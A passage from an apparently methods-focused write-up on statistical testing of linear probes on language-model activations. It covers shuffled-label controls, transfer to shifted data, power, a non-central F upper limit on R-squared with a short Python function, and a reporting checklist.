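For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) probes hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning for whether they lead to success. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the study's two controls gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than their counterparts trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of about 0.28 in the Llama model and 0.26 in the Qwen model. Position alone therefore can't explain the result.

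Shuffling labels within positions also works with the projected F-statistic. It is the same operation as shuffling them among prompts of similar length, and gives a p-value instead of a difference between scores.

Selectivity is hard to compare across tasks. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two measures of grammatical structure at every stage of training. The control labels depended only on the word, and word identity is very easy to decode from activations, so the control task was easier than the real one. The probes for grammatical structure could still have detected a real signal.

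A simple baseline can reveal a correlate more directly. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) predicted which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on one another. Five numbers describing the calls' positions gave an AUC of 0.792 without activations. Adding activations from the trained model raised this to 0.869, while adding those from a network with random weights lowered it to 0.738. Position accounted for most of the apparent signal, but the trained activations improved the prediction. The projected F-test makes the same comparison if one includes position as a nuisance variable.

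Adjustment works only for correlates the researcher has thought of and measured. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a wider range by training a probe on short character sequences from the text, without activations. If that probe does as well as the activation probe, surface wording may be the whole explanation. The study also projects activations to 64 random dimensions and rightly treats this as a compression comparison rather than a chance baseline, because the projected activations still contain signal.

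### Testing on shifted data

Correlates of a concept often differ between data sets, so a direction that keeps working on new data is more likely to track the concept itself. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers on textbook-style questions from one exam collection. On held-out questions in the same style, the AUC averaged 0.775 over four models. The study then changed the register, specialty and corpus one at a time.

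| Change in the test data | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
| Same facts in a different writing style | 0.10 |
| A second exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| A third exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of the training data made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so format wasn't the cause. By elimination, the study's explanation is how the exam writers constructed the questions, most plausibly the wrong answers. The direction evidently tracked correctness to some extent, but also something specific to the original exam.

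An F-test run on each collection separately could reject in all of them even if a different direction works in each, because it only tests whether *some* direction works. To test the same direction, the researcher trains a probe on the first data set, freezes it, and regresses the new labels on its scores. This is an F-test with a single column and no random projection. With 400 new prompts and balanced classes, it has 80% power if the frozen probe's AUC is about 0.58. A test on 80 random mixtures has the same power only if the signal would allow an AUC of 0.68 on those mixtures.

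Good transfer still doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models sequences of noisy symbols produced by a randomly changing hidden state, and probed for the best possible estimate of that state. In one type of sequence, the estimate was easy to read from the first three layers of Qwen3-1.7B. But replacing the whole activation in those layers with one from another sequence didn't shift the prediction as expected if the model were using the estimate. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe also worked well and the intervention failed entirely. A global test would very probably reject in both cases.

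### What a non-rejection leaves open

Now suppose that the regression of 400 balanced labels on 80 mixtures gives $R^2 = 0.22$. Then

$$F = \frac{0.22/80}{0.78/319}\approx 1.12,$$

with a p-value of 0.24, and the test doesn't reject.

For a $1/j$ spectrum and equal weights on the principal directions, the test fails to reject 39% of the time when the signal would let an ideal linear probe reach an AUC of 0.76, and 95% of the time when there is no signal. A non-rejection is therefore about 2.4 times as likely with no signal as with one of this size. Someone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now put the probability of no signal at about 71%, which is too low to conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept.

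A report should at least give the smallest signal that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. For this example, the retained signal strength must be 0.107, which means the mixtures must explain 9.7% of the label's variance in the population. If they keep 37% of the signal, as they do here, all 4,096 coordinates together must explain about 26%, which corresponds to an ideal AUC of 0.80. The calculation doesn't use the observed result, because power computed from the observed effect would only restate the p-value.

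### An upper limit on the retained signal

A small observed $F$ can also rule out large values of the population $R^2$. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (Campbell and Lakens, 2019) gives a test for this, which reverses the usual one by taking a large $R^2$ as the null hypothesis.

If the population $R^2$ is $\Delta$, the non-central F-distribution of the statistic has non-centrality

$$\frac{n\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

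The 95% upper limit is the $\Delta$ at which an F-statistic as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. A larger $\Delta$ would make such a low F-statistic even rarer. The function below computes the limit and needs the imports from the earlier code.

```
def upper_limit(F, n, k, level=0.95):
    df = n - k - 1
    if f.cdf(F, k, df) <= 1 - level:
        return 0.0
    nc = brentq(lambda c: ncf.cdf(F, k, df, c) - (1 - level),
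                1e-6, 10 * n)
    return nc / (n + nc)
```

For $F = 1.12$, the non-centrality at the limit is about 40.5, which gives $\Delta = 0.092$ and a retained signal strength of 0.101. The researcher can say with 95% confidence that these 80 mixtures explain at most 9.2% of the label's variance in the population. The sample $R^2$ of 0.22 is much higher because 80 useless columns would produce most of it by chance.

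For a yes/no label, the limit is exact if the mixtures meet the conditions of Hotelling's test. For a numerical label, such as a rating, the randomness of the activations slightly widens the distribution of $F$ when there is a signal. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (Campbell, 2020) gives an approximate limit for that case, which is 0.093 here. The R function printed in that paper halves the error rate it is given, so a request for a 90% limit returns a 95% one.

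Campbell and Lakens also describe a rule with three outcomes. The researcher decides beforehand on a margin below which $R^2$ is too small to matter. If the F-test rejects, the result is positive. If it doesn't, the result is negative when the upper limit is below the margin and inconclusive otherwise. The worked case is negative with a margin of 0.10 on the retained $R^2$, but inconclusive with a margin of 0.05.

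Narrow margins require large samples. Campbell and Lakens use the example of a trial that tested whether students report different drinking habits when they know a survey is about alcohol. With 4,580 students and only two regressors, Campbell and Lakens could rule out an $R^2$ of 1%. When there is no signal, a study with 400 prompts and 80 mixtures has an 80% chance of ruling out an $R^2$ of 10%. Ruling out 1% with the same chance would take roughly 3,800 prompts.

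A limit of exactly zero is a warning sign that the rows may be dependent. In this design, the limit is zero when $F$ is below about 0.74, which happens in only 5% of data sets with independent prompts and no signal. Matched pairs routinely produce values this low, so the researcher should check for dependence between rows before reporting a strong negative result.

### From the retained signal to the full signal

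The limit of 9.2% applies to the 80 mixtures. The $R^2$ for all 4,096 coordinates is the retained $R^2$ divided by the share of the signal that the projection keeps, and that share cannot be inferred from the non-rejection. The table gives the corresponding limit for all 4,096 coordinates under different assumptions about the share.

| Assumed spectrum and location of the signal | Share kept | Upper limit on the full $R^2$ | Best linear AUC not ruled out |
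|---|---|---|---|
| $j^{-1.5}$, equal weights | 86% | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| $1/j$, all in direction 10 | 59% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| $1/j$, equal weights | 37% | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| $1/j$, all in direction 80 | 15% | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| $1/j$, all in direction 300 | 4% | none | none |
| All variances equal | 2% | none | none |

If the projection keeps less than 9.2% of the signal, the result can't rule out even the strongest signal. A researcher who knows only the spectrum therefore has to state the limit conditionally, as in "if the label depends equally on all principal directions, the activations explain at most 25% of its variance". Planting signals in the study's own activations gives the same kind of conditional limit without relying on the approximate shares.

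Signals can lie in low-variance directions. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) decoded speech sounds from the top layers of one of the speech models it examined, even though those sounds accounted for a negligible fraction of the variance in the activations. Dai and colleagues found that the nine leading principal components contained an accurate estimate of the hidden state only in some early and late layers, but that 243 components were enough from layer 1 onward. A test that relies mostly on the leading directions could easily miss signals like these.

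The upper limit covers only linear signals. For example, when a label depends only on whether two coordinates have the same sign, the population $R^2$ can be zero even though those coordinates determine the label. An upper limit of 9.2%, or even 0.1%, is then correct. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can read. The conclusion after a non-rejection should therefore always include the word "linear".

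### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a result in either direction:

- **Unit of analysis:** what counts as one independent example, and how many rows each contributes.
- **Sizes:** $n$ with the number in each class, $p$ and $k$, and how the researcher chose $k$.
- **Seed:** the seed for the random matrix, and the number of projections if there were several.
- **Preprocessing:** centring, rescaling, removed components and nuisance variables.
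- **Calibration:** the F-distribution or shuffled labels, with the number of shuffles and any groups they preserved.
- **Number of tests:** every layer, position, label and value of $k$ tried, and the correction for them.
- **Detectable signal:** the retained signal that gives 80% power, the share assumed to survive projection, and the full signal this implies. After a non-rejection, add the upper limit.
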